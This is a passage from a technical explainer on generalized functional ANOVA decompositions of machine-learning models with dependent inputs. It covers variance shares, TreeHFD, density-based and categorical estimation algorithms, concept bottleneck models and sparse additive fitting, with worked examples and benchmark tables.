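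In the running example, f_1 has a variance of 1 + 0.16 × 2 = 1.32, since x1² − 1 has a variance of 2. The variance of f_2 is 0.32, and its covariance with f_1 is 0.08. The interaction is uncorrelated with both, so its variance is what remains of the total: 2.25 − 1.32 − 0.32 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.45. Dividing by 2.25 gives these shares:

| Component | Structural | Correlative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
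| f_1 | 0.587 | 0.036 | 0.622 |
| f_2 | 0.142 | 0.036 | 0.178 |
| f_12 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| All components containing x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.929 | 0.071 | 1 |

The interaction now accounts for a fifth of the variance, down from half when the inputs were independent. At a correlation of 0.9 it would account for only 0.7%, because x1 and x2 would be so similar that functions of one input could reproduce nearly all of the product. A small interaction share may therefore reflect the data more than the model. If the same model is later applied to less correlated inputs, the interaction will probably account for more of the variance.

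Combined shares can also be negative. In the example f = x1 + 0.2·x2 with a correlation of −0.8, the components are x1 and 0.2·x2, and the variance of f is 1 + 0.04 − 0.32 = 0.72. The structural contribution of x2 is 0.04 and its correlative contribution is −0.16. These sum to −0.12, so the combined share of x2 is −0.12/0.72 = −0.167, and the share of x1 is 1.167.

Each index is better read as a covariance with the output, which can be negative. Ferrere and colleagues describe it as the fraction of the output variance to which a group of inputs contributes, but a fraction cannot be negative. Here, the term 0.2·x2 tends to be low when the output is high, because it offsets part of the much larger effect of x1. Deleting that term would raise the variance of the output from 0.72 to 1. The negative index therefore means that x2 makes the predictions vary less, not that x2 is harmful or irrelevant.

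A combined share of zero is even easier to misread, because the model may still use the input. If we raise the coefficient of x2 from 0.2 to 0.8, its structural contribution is 0.64 and its correlative contribution is −0.64, so its combined share is exactly 0. The variance of f is then 0.36, so the structural share of x2 is 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.78. To check whether a component is zero, we have to look at its structural contribution, which is zero only if the component is zero.

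Reporting both contributions is therefore safer than reporting only their sum. Ferrere and colleagues go further and define a matrix whose entries are Cov(f_S, f_T)/Var(f). For x1 + 0.2·x2, the diagonal entries are 1.389 and 0.056, and both off-diagonal entries are −0.222. The four entries sum to 1, and the matrix shows which components offset each other. However, the matrix becomes large with more inputs. A model with eight inputs has 36 components of order one or two, and these alone have 630 covariances between distinct components.

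### Separating interactions from dependence

The structural and correlative contributions both change with the dependence between inputs, so neither isolates the effect of the model's formula. Il Idrissi and colleagues also propose a different pair of measures, meant to separate "pure interaction" effects from the effects of dependence.

We measure the pure interaction effect of a set S by computing its ordinary Sobol index as if the inputs were independent, with each keeping its own distribution, and multiplying the index by the actual variance of f. In the running example, the index is 0.5 for both x1 and the pair x1 and x2, so both have a pure interaction effect of 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125. The name is misleading for single inputs, where the measure describes a main effect. Treating the inputs as independent also brings back the extrapolation problem.

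The dependence effect of S is the variance of the difference between f_S, which is an oblique projection of f, and the orthogonal projection of f onto the functions that could serve as f_S. For a single input, the orthogonal projection is E[f | X_i] minus the mean. In the running example, the two projections differ by 0.1·(x1² − 1) for x1, with variance 0.02, and by 0.5·x2 + 0.1·(x2² − 1) for x2, with variance 0.27.

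For x3 the oblique projection is zero, so the dependence effect is the whole variance of E[f | X3], which is 0.375. This is the largest dependence effect of the three inputs, even though f does not use x3. It is a reasonable description of x3, which is connected with the output only through the other inputs, but it does not measure how much f uses x3. The two measures also do not divide the variance between them, because the pure interaction effects already add up to 2.25, the full variance of f, without the dependence effects.

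### An explicit formula for binary and categorical inputs

The theorems above establish that the components exist, but give no formula for them. For inputs with a finite number of values, Ferrere and colleagues found one. Their 2025 paper covers binary inputs for which every combination of values has positive probability. For each set S, it defines the function

e_S(x) = (−1)^(sum of the inputs in S) / P_S(x_S),

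where P_S(x_S) is the probability of that combination of the inputs in S. Each component is then a single number β_S times e_S.

Dividing by the probability makes e_S hierarchically orthogonal whatever the dependence between the inputs. To check this, we average e_S over one of its inputs while holding the others fixed. Multiplying each value by its conditional probability cancels the denominator, except for a factor that is the same for both values. The two terms are therefore +1 and −1 times the same factor, and they add up to zero.

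As an example, let two binary inputs be equal in 80% of cases, with probability 0.4 for each of the two equal pairs and 0.1 for each unequal one. Let f be their product, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The function e_12 is 2.5 when the inputs are equal and −10 when they are not. Each main-effect function is 2 when its input is 0 and −2 when it is 1. There are four possible cases and four unknown numbers, and solving the equations gives:

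- a constant of 0.4
- a main effect for each input of 0.25 when it is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0
- an interaction of 0.1 when the inputs are equal and −0.4 when they are not.

When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1. If the inputs were independent fair coin flips, the main effects would be the same, but the constant would be 0.25, and the interaction would be 0.25 for equal inputs and −0.25 for unequal ones.

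Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, extend this to inputs with any finite number of categories. An input with N categories needs N − 1 functions for its main effect, each comparing one category with the last. For a group of inputs, we multiply such comparisons and again divide by the probability. If the first input has three categories and the second has four, there are 12 functions, one for each combination of categories: 1 constant, 2 + 3 main-effect functions and 6 interaction functions.

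The functions have a closed form, but their coefficients still come from a system of linear equations with one equation for each combination of categories. Ten inputs with four categories each would need about a million equations.

The cancellation requires every combination of input values to be possible, although they say that the result holds without any assumption on the distribution. In one of their examples, two binary inputs are never both 1. The function e_12 then has mean −1 instead of 0, so any decomposition that uses it violates hierarchical orthogonality. They leave e_12 out, because a constant and two main effects can reproduce every function of the three remaining cases. The generalized decomposition is still unique, and its interaction is zero for every possible model. The model's formula may well contain an interaction, but only a case with both inputs equal to 1 would reveal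 it.

With exact duplicates, uniqueness is lost too, and the exclusion property fails with it.

Splitting each component's value at a point equally among its inputs gives another version of SHAP. In the running example at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, where the output is 0, this version gives 1.35 to x1 and −1.85 to x2, while interventional SHAP gives 0.75 and −1.25. Both versions give x3 zero and add up to −0.5, the output minus its mean. This point is unusual because x1 and x2 are positively correlated but have opposite signs. The generalized version accounts for this through f_12, which is −3.7 here, so its values are larger in magnitude.

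### A basis for continuous inputs

For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* uses the same idea with polynomials in place of signs. The inputs must lie between −1 and 1, with a density between two positive constants. The method starts from the Legendre polynomials, a standard family that begins with x and (3x² − 1)/2. Apart from the constant one, each of them integrates to zero between −1 and 1. For a set S, we multiply one such polynomial for each input in S and divide the product by the density of X_S:

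ξ_S(x) = (product of polynomials, one for each input in S) / p_S(x_S).

When we average this over one input given the others, the density cancels and leaves the integral of a polynomial, which is zero. So every ξ_S satisfies hierarchical orthogonality.

Ferrere and colleagues illustrate their theory with three inputs whose joint density is

p(x) = (1 + ρ·(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3)) / 8.

Each input is uniform by itself, so the main-effect functions are ordinary polynomials. Each pair has the density (1 + ρ·x1·x2)/4, and the simplest interaction function is proportional to

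x1·x2 / (1 + ρ·x1·x2).

If ρ is zero, this is the plain product. Otherwise the denominator makes the function smaller where the two inputs are likely to occur together and larger where they are unlikely to, by just enough to make it uncorrelated with any function of x1 alone or x2 alone.

Showing that these functions can represent every f takes more work, because there are infinitely many of them and they are correlated. Coefficients could in principle grow without limit while their terms cancel. Ferrere and colleagues rule this out by proving that the functions form a Riesz basis. Every f with finite variance therefore has exactly one set of coefficients, and the mean square of f lies between two fixed positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients.

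The proof compares the new functions with the undivided products of Legendre polynomials, which are already known to represent every such f. Dividing a product for the set S by p_S gives another function of X_S, so its expansion in the old products involves only S and its subsets. If we order the sets by size, the matrix that converts the old functions to the new ones is therefore block triangular. Such a matrix is invertible if its diagonal blocks are, and these are invertible because p_S stays between two positive constants.

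The component f_S is then the sum of all the terms that belong to S. This gives an explicit description of every function that can appear as a component, which earlier existence theorems did not provide. We can find a model's components by estimating coefficients, much as in a polynomial chaos expansion. But the basis functions are correlated with each other, and we need to know the density of every group of inputs whose component we want.

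## Computing the generalized decomposition of a trained model from data

We could decompose the running example by hand because we knew its formula and the exact distribution of its inputs. For a trained model, we usually have only the model itself and a table of inputs from an unknown distribution. Estimating that distribution accurately is very difficult with more than a few inputs. Lengerich and co-authors' earlier algorithm for tree models (2020) avoids this estimation by taking the distribution as given.

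More recent methods need much less information about the distribution of the inputs. For models made of decision trees, we only need to count how many rows of the data fall into certain boxes in the input space. For other models, we can estimate the densities of single inputs and pairs of inputs, or work directly with the observed combinations of values if the inputs are categorical.

### How TreeHFD works

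A decision tree makes the same prediction everywhere within a leaf, so a finite list of numbers describes it completely. TreeHFD, the algorithm Bénard introduced, describes each component in the same way:

1. Take one tree and list the values at which it splits each input. These values cut each input's range into intervals, and the intervals of two or more inputs form a grid.
2. Treat each component as constant within each cell. A main effect then has one unknown number per interval, and the component of a pair has one per rectangle.
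3. Count the rows of the table in each cell.
4. Choose the numbers that minimize the loss below.
5. Repeat this for every tree, and add up the components that belong to the same set of inputs.

For a tree with prediction t(x) and components g_S, the loss is

average of (t(x) − Σ g_S(x_S))² + Σ p(A) · (average of g_S in A)².

The first average is over the rows of the table. The last sum runs over every set S, every input i in S, and every grid cell A of the other inputs in S, where p(A) is the share of rows in A. The loss grows if the components do not add up to the tree's prediction or violate hierarchical orthogonality, which requires g_S to average zero over x_i within each cell A. Each term in the loss is the square of a linear expression, so ordinary least squares finds the minimum.

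Consider a tree that predicts 1 when x1 and x2 are both positive and 0 otherwise. It splits each input at zero, so the grid has four cells. If the inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, a third of the rows have two positive inputs, a third have two negative ones, and a sixth fall in each of the other two cells. The solution is

- a constant of 1/3
- a main effect for each input of 1/4 when it is positive and −1/4 when it is negative
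- an interaction of 1/6 when the signs agree and −1/3 when they differ.

When both inputs are positive, the four terms add up to 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 1. An input x3 contributes nothing, because the tree never splits on it.

This only approximates the generalized decomposition of the tree. As x1 rises from 0 to 3, x2 becomes steadily more likely to be positive, so the exact main effects are curved. TreeHFD ignores such changes within a cell, in effect replacing the input density with its average over the cell.

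Treating the trees separately keeps the grids small. A tree with six levels has at most 63 splits, or about eight for each of the eight housing inputs, so the grid for a pair of inputs has roughly 80 cells. If we merged the splits of 100 such trees, the grid for a pair could have 600,000 cells, far more than the 20,640 rows in the table.

Even the small grids can have empty cells, because they are finer than the tree's leaves. TreeHFD gives an empty cell the value of its largest neighbour that contains data, so the components there are guesses.

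By default, TreeHFD includes only main effects and pairwise interactions, and only those whose inputs occur together on some path through the tree. If the tree also has interactions of order three or more, the loss usually cannot reach zero. The solution then has some prediction error, and its components deviate slightly from orthogonality.

### What the theorems cover

Bénard proves that, for a fixed tree model, the estimated components of each tree converge to the exact components of the version with averaged densities as the table grows. The theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a box, with a density between two positive constants, and that TreeHFD includes every order up to the depth of the trees. It also assumes that the table is separate from the training data, although the simulation described below used the same data for both. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so we cannot use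 it to calculate how many rows we need.

Hierarchical orthogonality holds only approximately for the sum of the trees, because each tree has its own grid. Bénard bounds the remaining covariance between a component and the components for subsets of its inputs. The bound is proportional to the largest change in the input density within any cell.

Another theorem shows that, for each tree, the inputs whose components are all zero are the same ones that interventional SHAP ignores. TreeHFD therefore does not credit unused inputs, which observational SHAP can do, and it avoids the unrealistic input combinations that interventional SHAP uses.

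However, this theorem rarely gives exact zeros in practice. A boosted model with hundreds of trees will usually split a few times on an irrelevant input because of noise in the training data. The model then uses that input, so the input's components are small but not zero.

### A test with known components

To measure the errors, Bénard simulated six standard normal inputs, with every pair correlated at 0.5, and the outcome

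Y = sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4 + noise.

The inputs x5 and x6 are irrelevant. Each product has the same decomposition as in the running example, so the exact main effect of x2, for instance, is 0.4·(x2² − 1). Bénard trained an xgboost model with 100 trees on 5,000 rows and compared TreeHFD with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for the SHAP values of tree models that can also report main effects and pair interactions separately. The errors below are mean squared errors, and the exact variances show how large they are in relation to each component:

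| Component | Exact variance | TreeHFD error | TreeSHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| f_2 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| f_3 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| f_4 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| f_5 and f_6, each | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| f_12 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| f_34 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

For the interaction f_12, the TreeHFD error is 9% of the component's variance and the TreeSHAP error is 78%. Both are measured against the true regression function m, so they include the xgboost model's own error.

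TreeSHAP is not designed to estimate the generalized decomposition, so its larger errors are expected. More surprisingly, it came closer to this decomposition than to the ones behind interventional and observational SHAP. Its errors sum to about 1.2 for the generalized decomposition, 2.7 for the interventional one and 4.4 for the observational one. Part of the interventional error comes from constant offsets. The interventional main effects of x2, x3 and x4 are constant at −0.5 instead of averaging zero, which can add 0.25 to an error without changing the shape of a curve.

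When Bénard repeated the experiment with different numbers of rows, the summed TreeHFD error fell from 1.94 with 100 rows to 0.14 with 10,000, partly because the xgboost model also improved. But the TreeSHAP error stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 from 1,000 rows onwards.

Tree depth made little difference as long as the trees could represent interactions. The summed error was 1.49 for trees with a single split, 0.34 for two levels, and 0.19 to 0.26 for three to seven levels. TreeHFD did worse on a random forest, with errors of 0.15 for f_1 and 0.29 for f_34. Bénard attributes this to forests choosing their splits one input at a time.

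An EBM, which builds curves and heat maps from the start, matched TreeHFD on most components but gave the irrelevant inputs x5 and x6 small curves. The combined error of these two curves stayed near 0.025 as the data grew from 10,000 to 40,000 rows, while the TreeHFD error fell from 0.002 to about 0.0005. This is probably because an EBM fits its one-input curves before its pair terms. The best sum of one-input functions for this outcome includes 0.074·(x² − 1) for each irrelevant input, which gives a combined error of 0.022, close to the measured 0.025.

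### Nine public datasets

Bénard also applied TreeHFD to xgboost models for nine public datasets, using main effects and pairwise interactions. The residual is the share of the model's output variance that the components do not reproduce. The last two columns give the largest absolute correlation between an interaction and the main effect of one of its variables. They include only interactions that account for at least 1% of the output variance, and a dash means there were none.

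| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | TreeHFD residual | Correlation, TreeHFD | Correlation, TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,176 | 9 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Bike rentals | 17,389 | 8 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 8 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Nutrition | 2,278 | 7 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.43 |
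| Parkinson's | 5,875 | 19 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | 0.1% | – | 0.9 |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 81 | 1% | – | – |

The small residuals mean that interactions among three or more inputs contribute little to these models, even with 81 inputs. A correlation of 0.85, as for TreeSHAP on the abalone data, means that an interaction plot largely repeats a main effect and would mislead someone who reads it as an interaction.

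The low correlations for TreeHFD are encouraging, but they do not establish hierarchical orthogonality, which requires an interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of each of its inputs, not just with the estimated main effects. In the running example with correlated inputs, x1 and x1·x2 are uncorrelated, but x1·x2 is not a valid interaction because it is correlated with x1². The exact components for these datasets are unknown, so the simulation is better evidence that the individual curves are right.

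On the housing data, TreeSHAP attributes 16% of the output variance to the interaction of latitude and longitude, while TreeHFD attributes 4%. The TreeHFD curve for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area that is barely visible in the TreeSHAP curve. The lower prices in the north and east of California appear in the main effects under TreeHFD, but in the interaction under TreeSHAP.

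TreeSHAP's main effects were also noisier than TreeHFD's. For each row, Bénard took the ten rows with the most similar value of one input and measured the variance of that input's main effect among them. On the housing data, this variance averaged 5% of the main effect's total variance for TreeSHAP and 0.07% for TreeHFD. A TreeHFD main effect is a function of one input, so rows with similar values of that input usually get the same main effect. TreeSHAP spreads interactions among three or more inputs over the lower-order terms, so its main effect for longitude can also depend on the other inputs.

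### A method for any model

TreeHFD needs the splits of every tree, so it doesn't work on a neural network or a model that its owner keeps private. Ferrere and colleagues' method in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* needs only the model's outputs on the rows of the table. It uses their basis for continuous inputs, in which each function is a product of polynomials divided by a density.

1. Standardize each input and apply the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. This relabelling does not change the components.
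2. Estimate the density of each input and each pair as a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials. Each weight is an average over the rows. Replace any estimated density below a small floor, usually 0.01, with the floor.
3. Build the basis functions up to a chosen order, one or two, and a chosen polynomial degree, at most 10.
4. Select the useful functions with least-angle regression, which adds them gradually, and a criterion that penalizes long lists.
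5. Fit the coefficients of the selected functions by least squares, and shift each component to average zero.

Limiting the order keeps the number of functions manageable. With 8 inputs and degree 10, there are 2,881 functions up to order two. The superconductor data has 81 inputs and would need 324,811, so Ferrere and colleagues used only main effects, which need 811.

The method was applied to four types of model: xgboost, a neural network, an EBM and a neural additive model, which is a sum of one-input neural networks. The table gives the share of the variance in each model's output that the components reproduced. An asterisk marks results that use main effects only.

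| Dataset | xgboost | Neural network | EBM | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | – |
| California housing | 0.86 | 0.88* | 0.89 | 0.94* |
| Census income | 0.91* | 0.94* | 0.90* | – |
| Electrical grid | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00* |
| Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00* |
| Superconductors | 0.86* | 0.89* | 0.88* | – |

On the housing data, the 6% missing for the neural additive model must come from the estimation, since that model has only main effects.

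TreeHFD left much less unexplained on the three datasets that both studies used with xgboost: 3% instead of 8% for bike rentals, and 1% instead of 14% for both housing and superconductors. This is not a controlled comparison, because the xgboost models had different settings and the 14% for superconductors is without interactions. But we would expect a gap in this direction, since polynomials cannot follow the jumps of a tree model as closely as a grid made from the model's own splits.

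Ferrere and colleagues argue that explaining the last few percent is undesirable, because methods that account for the whole prediction, such as SHAP, produce noisy curves. This is reasonable for seeing the main patterns but less convincing for auditing individual predictions. If the components miss 14% of the variance, their typical error is 37% of the standard deviation of the model's output.

On a laptop, the method took about 11 seconds to decompose the xgboost model for the housing data, including pairwise interactions, and 0.6 seconds to compute the main effects of the model for the census data, which has 48,842 rows.

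The new method also ranks inputs much as SHAP does, with a rank correlation with TreeSHAP that averaged 0.91 over five datasets. The correlation was lowest for bike rentals (0.76), probably in part because of the day of the week, which received 1.5% of the total importance from the new method and 9.9% from TreeSHAP. The new method's ranking used only main effects, while SHAP values include a share of each interaction, and Bénard found that the strongest interaction in these data is between the hour and the day of the week.

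### Where density estimates cause trouble

The basis functions are hierarchically orthogonal only if the densities are correct. Ferrere and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is enough, because the constraint depends more on the overall shape of the density than on its value at each point. In their tests, the largest correlation between an interaction and a main effect was below 0.1. Bénard used the same limited check.

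Dividing by an estimated density is least reliable where data are sparse. If the true density is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, the basis function is half as large as it should be. The floor on the density prevents extreme values but replaces the estimate with an arbitrary number. Many real inputs also violate the theory's requirement that the density stay between two positive constants. After the hyperbolic tangent transformation, the density of a normally distributed input falls to zero at both ends of the range, and a discrete input such as the day of the week has no density.

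The method recovered the exact main effects in a simulation with three inputs, but the test was easy. The correlation between inputs was only 0.17, and the function was a sum of the method's own basis functions, with degrees within the method's limit.

No one has proved that the estimates converge to the exact components or established a convergence rate. A proof would have to account for the combined errors from estimating the densities, limiting the order and degree, and fitting correlated basis functions. Ferrere and colleagues leave this to future work. A user can check how much of the model the components reproduce, but cannot calculate how far an estimated curve may be from the true one.

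### Categorical inputs

When all the inputs are categorical, we can replace densities with observed frequencies, but there can be too many combinations of their values to solve one equation for each. For example, a mushroom dataset with 22 inputs has about 10¹⁴ possible combinations but only 8,124 rows.

A function on r distinct rows is a list of r numbers, so r basis functions are enough to reproduce it. Ferrere and colleagues use this fact in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. Their algorithm goes through the basis functions in order, starting with the constant, then those of single inputs, then pairs, and so on. It keeps a function only if the ones already kept cannot reproduce it on the observed rows. It stops when it has r functions or reaches a user-set limit, and then solves for the coefficients.

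For a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, 86 functions of single inputs reproduced the predicted probabilities almost perfectly, in 0.3 seconds. Odour was among the most important inputs, as expected from what is known about these data. Main effects alone did much worse on other models:

| Dataset | Inputs | Functions | Share of variance reproduced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
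| Mushrooms | 22 | 86 | about 1 | 0.3 s |
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | 83 | 0.45 | 10 s |
| Dota 2 matches | 113 | 112 | 0.36 | 23 s |
| Poker hands | 10 | 76 | 0.003 | 1.8 s |

The poker result makes sense because a single card gives almost no information about whether a hand contains a pair or a straight. With 5,000 functions, which include interactions, the algorithm gave the cards' ranks about ten times as much importance as their suits. This agrees with the rules of poker, where suits matter only for flushes.

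The largest test used a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 784 black-or-white pixels as inputs and 60,000 images. Main effects alone reproduced 54% of the variance in the predicted probability of a 3. Adding interactions raised this to 77% with 2,500 functions and 86% with 10,000, which took 15 minutes. To make the computation feasible, Ferrere and colleagues dropped pixels that are always black and looked for interactions only between nearby pixels. As expected, for an image of an 8, the pixels on the left that close its two loops lowered the predicted probability of a 3.

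If the algorithm uses as many functions as there are distinct rows, it can reproduce any model exactly, even one with random outputs. Reproducing many rows is therefore weak evidence that a model is simple if it takes many functions. The mushroom result is informative because 86 functions were enough for 8,124 rows.

Because so few of the possible combinations are observed, the decomposition is also not unique, and the order of the inputs can determine which of them are assigned components. Ferrere and colleagues tested the function sign(x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3), where x3 is an exact copy of x2. The algorithm gave x3 no components because x2 comes before it. If we swapped the two columns, x3 would get the components instead of x2.

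They also checked the algorithm on two datasets that contain every combination of input values exactly once, so the inputs are independent and the results should equal SHAP values. They report that the results agree with those of KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by sampling. But for one input of a model that rates cars, the mean squared difference was 0.029, or a typical difference of 0.17 in a predicted probability. Some of that must be sampling error in KernelSHAP, but the difference is too large to count as close agreement.

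### Choosing between the methods

| | TreeHFD | Density-based method | Categorical algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Tree models with readable splits | Any | Any |
| Inputs | Numbers, or categories as 0/1 columns | Numbers | Categories |
| Time in published tests | Under 1 minute for 5,000 rows and 100 trees | 0.01 to 11 seconds | 0.3 seconds to about 40 minutes |
| Main cause of high cost | Deep trees | Many inputs, if pairs are included | Many functions |
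| Where data are sparse | Copies values from neighbouring cells | Sets a floor for the density | Several decompositions fit equally well |
| Convergence | Proved for each tree, without a rate | Not proved | Not needed if the observed frequencies are the target |

For a boosted model with shallow trees, TreeHFD is the best supported of the three. Its running time grows linearly with the number of rows and hardly depends on the number of inputs. When there are many inputs, the running time grows exponentially with tree depth, so a random forest usually needs pruning first. Bénard cut the forest in the simulation to ten levels. Pruning replaces the lower branches with their average prediction, so the decomposition describes a simplified forest.

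Tree programs often encode an input with five categories as five columns of zeros and ones, which TreeHFD treats as five separate inputs. It can then report interactions between columns of the same input, even though two of these columns can never both be 1. The categorical algorithm avoids this by treating the input as a whole.

For neural networks with numerical inputs, only the density-based method applies. Estimating main effects and pairwise interactions together is practical with perhaps a dozen inputs. Estimating main effects alone is practical with many more, but leaving out the interactions can produce a nonzero main effect for an input the model doesn't use.

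### From explaining a model to replacing it

The decomposition can also serve as the model itself. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify images. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can understand, such as "markings and lanes for traffic", and then predicts the class from these scores alone. The scores come from CLIP, a neural network that measures how well a text matches an image. Most such models combine the scores linearly, often using dozens of concepts per class.

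The new version trains an xgboost model on the scores for each class and decomposes it into main effects with TreeHFD. It keeps the concepts whose main effects have the most variance, retrains xgboost on them and decomposes the retrained model. If a main effect in the first decomposition mostly rises or mostly falls, the retrained model must follow that direction throughout. The prediction is the sum of the main effects from the second decomposition.

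To test whether the method picks relevant concepts, the researchers added decoys, made by mixing the scores of real concepts with noise. The table compares the two approaches when each class uses five concepts on average:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, TreeHFD | Decoys among chosen concepts, linear | Decoys, TreeHFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 0.575 | 0.677 | 78% | 0% |
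| xView | 3 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 59% | 0% |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 0.830 | 0.864 | 50% | 0% |
| RESISC | 45 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 42% | 3.5% |
| CUB | 200 | 0.441 | 0.404 | 72% | 24% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.412 | 0.605 | 72% | 3.8% |

The linear models included many decoys because correlated concepts can compensate for each other's errors when the true relationship is curved. Even without decoys, the linear model for satellite images gave "Sea & Lake" a higher probability when streetlights and road signs were detected.

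Bénard and colleagues prove that irrelevant concepts have no components in the decomposition of the true class probabilities. Their result does not guarantee that a trained model ignores these concepts. It also applies to the full decomposition, whereas the method keeps only main effects. For example, on the CUB data, which have only about 30 images per class, 24% of the chosen concepts were decoys, and the linear model was more accurate.

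Because the prediction is a sum of curves, we can also find a small set of concepts whose scores are enough to guarantee the predicted class. We keep the scores of some concepts and set the others to the values that are worst for that class. If the model still predicts the class, the concepts we kept are sufficient. For one satellite image of a highway, four of the seven concepts that affect the highway score were sufficient, including "on-ramps and off-ramps".

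The method has also been used to imitate a detector that finds vehicles, aircraft and boats in satellite images. With five concepts per class, the imitation matched the detector's class for 90% of objects, averaged over the classes, compared with 67% for a linear model. It explains how the detector classifies an object but not how it locates one. The explanation also depends on CLIP's scores. If the score for "road" partly measures something else in the image, the curve for "road" will describe that too.

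## Fitting models that have few non-zero terms

We can train a model in which most terms are zero by design, instead of decomposing a finished model and hoping that most of its terms are negligible. A reader then has fewer plots to check, and we have fewer coefficients to estimate from the training data. Choosing the terms is difficult because there can be hundreds of possible pairs of inputs, and we rarely know in advance which ones matter.

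### Adding selected pairs

A generalized additive model is a constant plus one curve per input. Lou, Caruana, Gehrke and Hooker added heat maps for a few chosen pairs in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), and called the result GA2M. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits such a model in three stages:

1. Grow thousands of very small trees, each of which uses one input and corrects a little of the remaining error. Take the inputs in turn, so that none of them gets all the credit for what several share. The trees for one input add up to its curve.
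2. Rank every pair by how well it could explain what the curves leave over. For speed, cut each of the two inputs once, predict the average leftover in each of the four resulting boxes, and record how much the squared error falls with the best cuts.
3. Fit heat maps for the highest-ranked pairs, using small trees that may split on both inputs.

In the running example with independent inputs, f = x1 + x1·x2, the first stage finds the curve x1 and leaves x1·x2. The best cuts for x1 and x2 are both at zero. The four boxes then predict 0.64 when x1 and x2 have the same sign and −0.64 when they don't, which removes 41% of the leftover variance. The other two pairs remove nothing except by chance, so the program picks x1 and x2 even though x2 has no main effect.

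The ranking fails for an outcome such as x1·x2·x3. For any pair, the leftover averages zero in all four boxes, wherever we cut.

### Penalties that switch off components

We could also start with many components and penalize the model for using them. The usual penalty on squared size does not produce zeros. Suppose a component would have standard deviation s without a penalty, and we choose a new standard deviation c by minimizing

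½(s − c)² + ½λc².

The solution is c = s/(1 + λ), which is smaller than s but never zero. If we penalize the size itself instead of its square, we minimize

½(s − c)² + λc,

and the solution is c = s − λ when s is larger than λ, and exactly zero otherwise. With λ = 0.1, a component with standard deviation 1 shrinks to 0.9, and one with standard deviation 0.05 disappears.

Lin and Zhang's COSSO (2006) and the sparse additive models of Ravikumar and co-authors (2009) use this idea. COSSO measures a component's size partly by how wiggly it is, and it can include interactions. Sparse additive models in their basic form have only main effects, and can handle more inputs than rows. In the running example, a basic sparse additive model would keep x1 and drop x2, whose main effect is zero, and so fail to explain half the variance.

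These penalties also shrink the components they keep. With λ = 0.1, the two components of the running example would each lose a tenth of their height. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose the components, then refit them without it.

Exact zeros can appear even without a penalty of this kind. Ruan and colleagues study a kernel model that multiplies each input by a learned weight, with no penalty on the weights. They prove that the weights of irrelevant inputs are exactly zero at every point where training can settle, as long as the model there has learned something about the outcome. The proof assumes unlimited data and irrelevant inputs that are normally distributed and independent of the relevant ones.

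They also show that a main effect can help training find an interaction. Training can get stuck on x1·x2 because neither input helps alone. But with a Laplace kernel, a small smoothness penalty and independent relevant inputs, x1 in the running example gets a non-zero weight because it has a main effect. Once that weight is clearly above zero, training cannot converge until x2 has a non-zero weight too.

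### Fitting cosines and dropping small terms

A more direct method is to fit all the low-order terms, measure them, drop the small ones and fit again. Potts and Schmischke do this with cosines in *Interpretable Approximation of High-Dimensional Data*. They rescale each input to lie between 0 and 1 and use the functions √2·cos(πkx) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, together with products of these for pairs of inputs. They estimate the coefficients by least squares with a mild penalty, then compute the Sobol indices from the squared coefficients.

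Their first test used a standard function by Friedman,

10·sin(πx1x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 + 5x5,

with ten inputs, five of them unused. They had 200 rows, with noise of variance 1 in the outcomes. The table shows the mean squared error on 1,000 new rows as they removed terms, using the best settings they tried at each stage.

| Terms in the fit, besides the constant | Coefficients | Error |
|---|---|---|
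| All 175 up to order 3 | 196 | 21.87 |
| All 55 up to order 2 | 76 | 4.99 |
| The 15 up to order 2 for inputs 1 to 5 | 116 | 2.50 |
| The five main effects and the pair x1, x2 | 35 | 1.36 |

The new rows contain noise too, so we wouldn't expect any method to get much below 1. Allowing three-way interactions made the first fit much worse, because it then had almost as many coefficients as rows. But that fit still ranked the five used inputs above the others and led to the same final model. A common screening method based on mutual information did not separate the used inputs from the unused ones. In one setting, it gave the unused x10 a score of 0.11 and x3, which is used, only 0.05.

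Potts and Schmischke then compared the method with published results for two more Friedman functions. The noise column shows the error that a perfect model would still have.

| Function | Noise | Linear model | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine | Selected cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman 1 | 1 | 7.71 | 6.02 | 9.21 | 4.36 | 1.43 |
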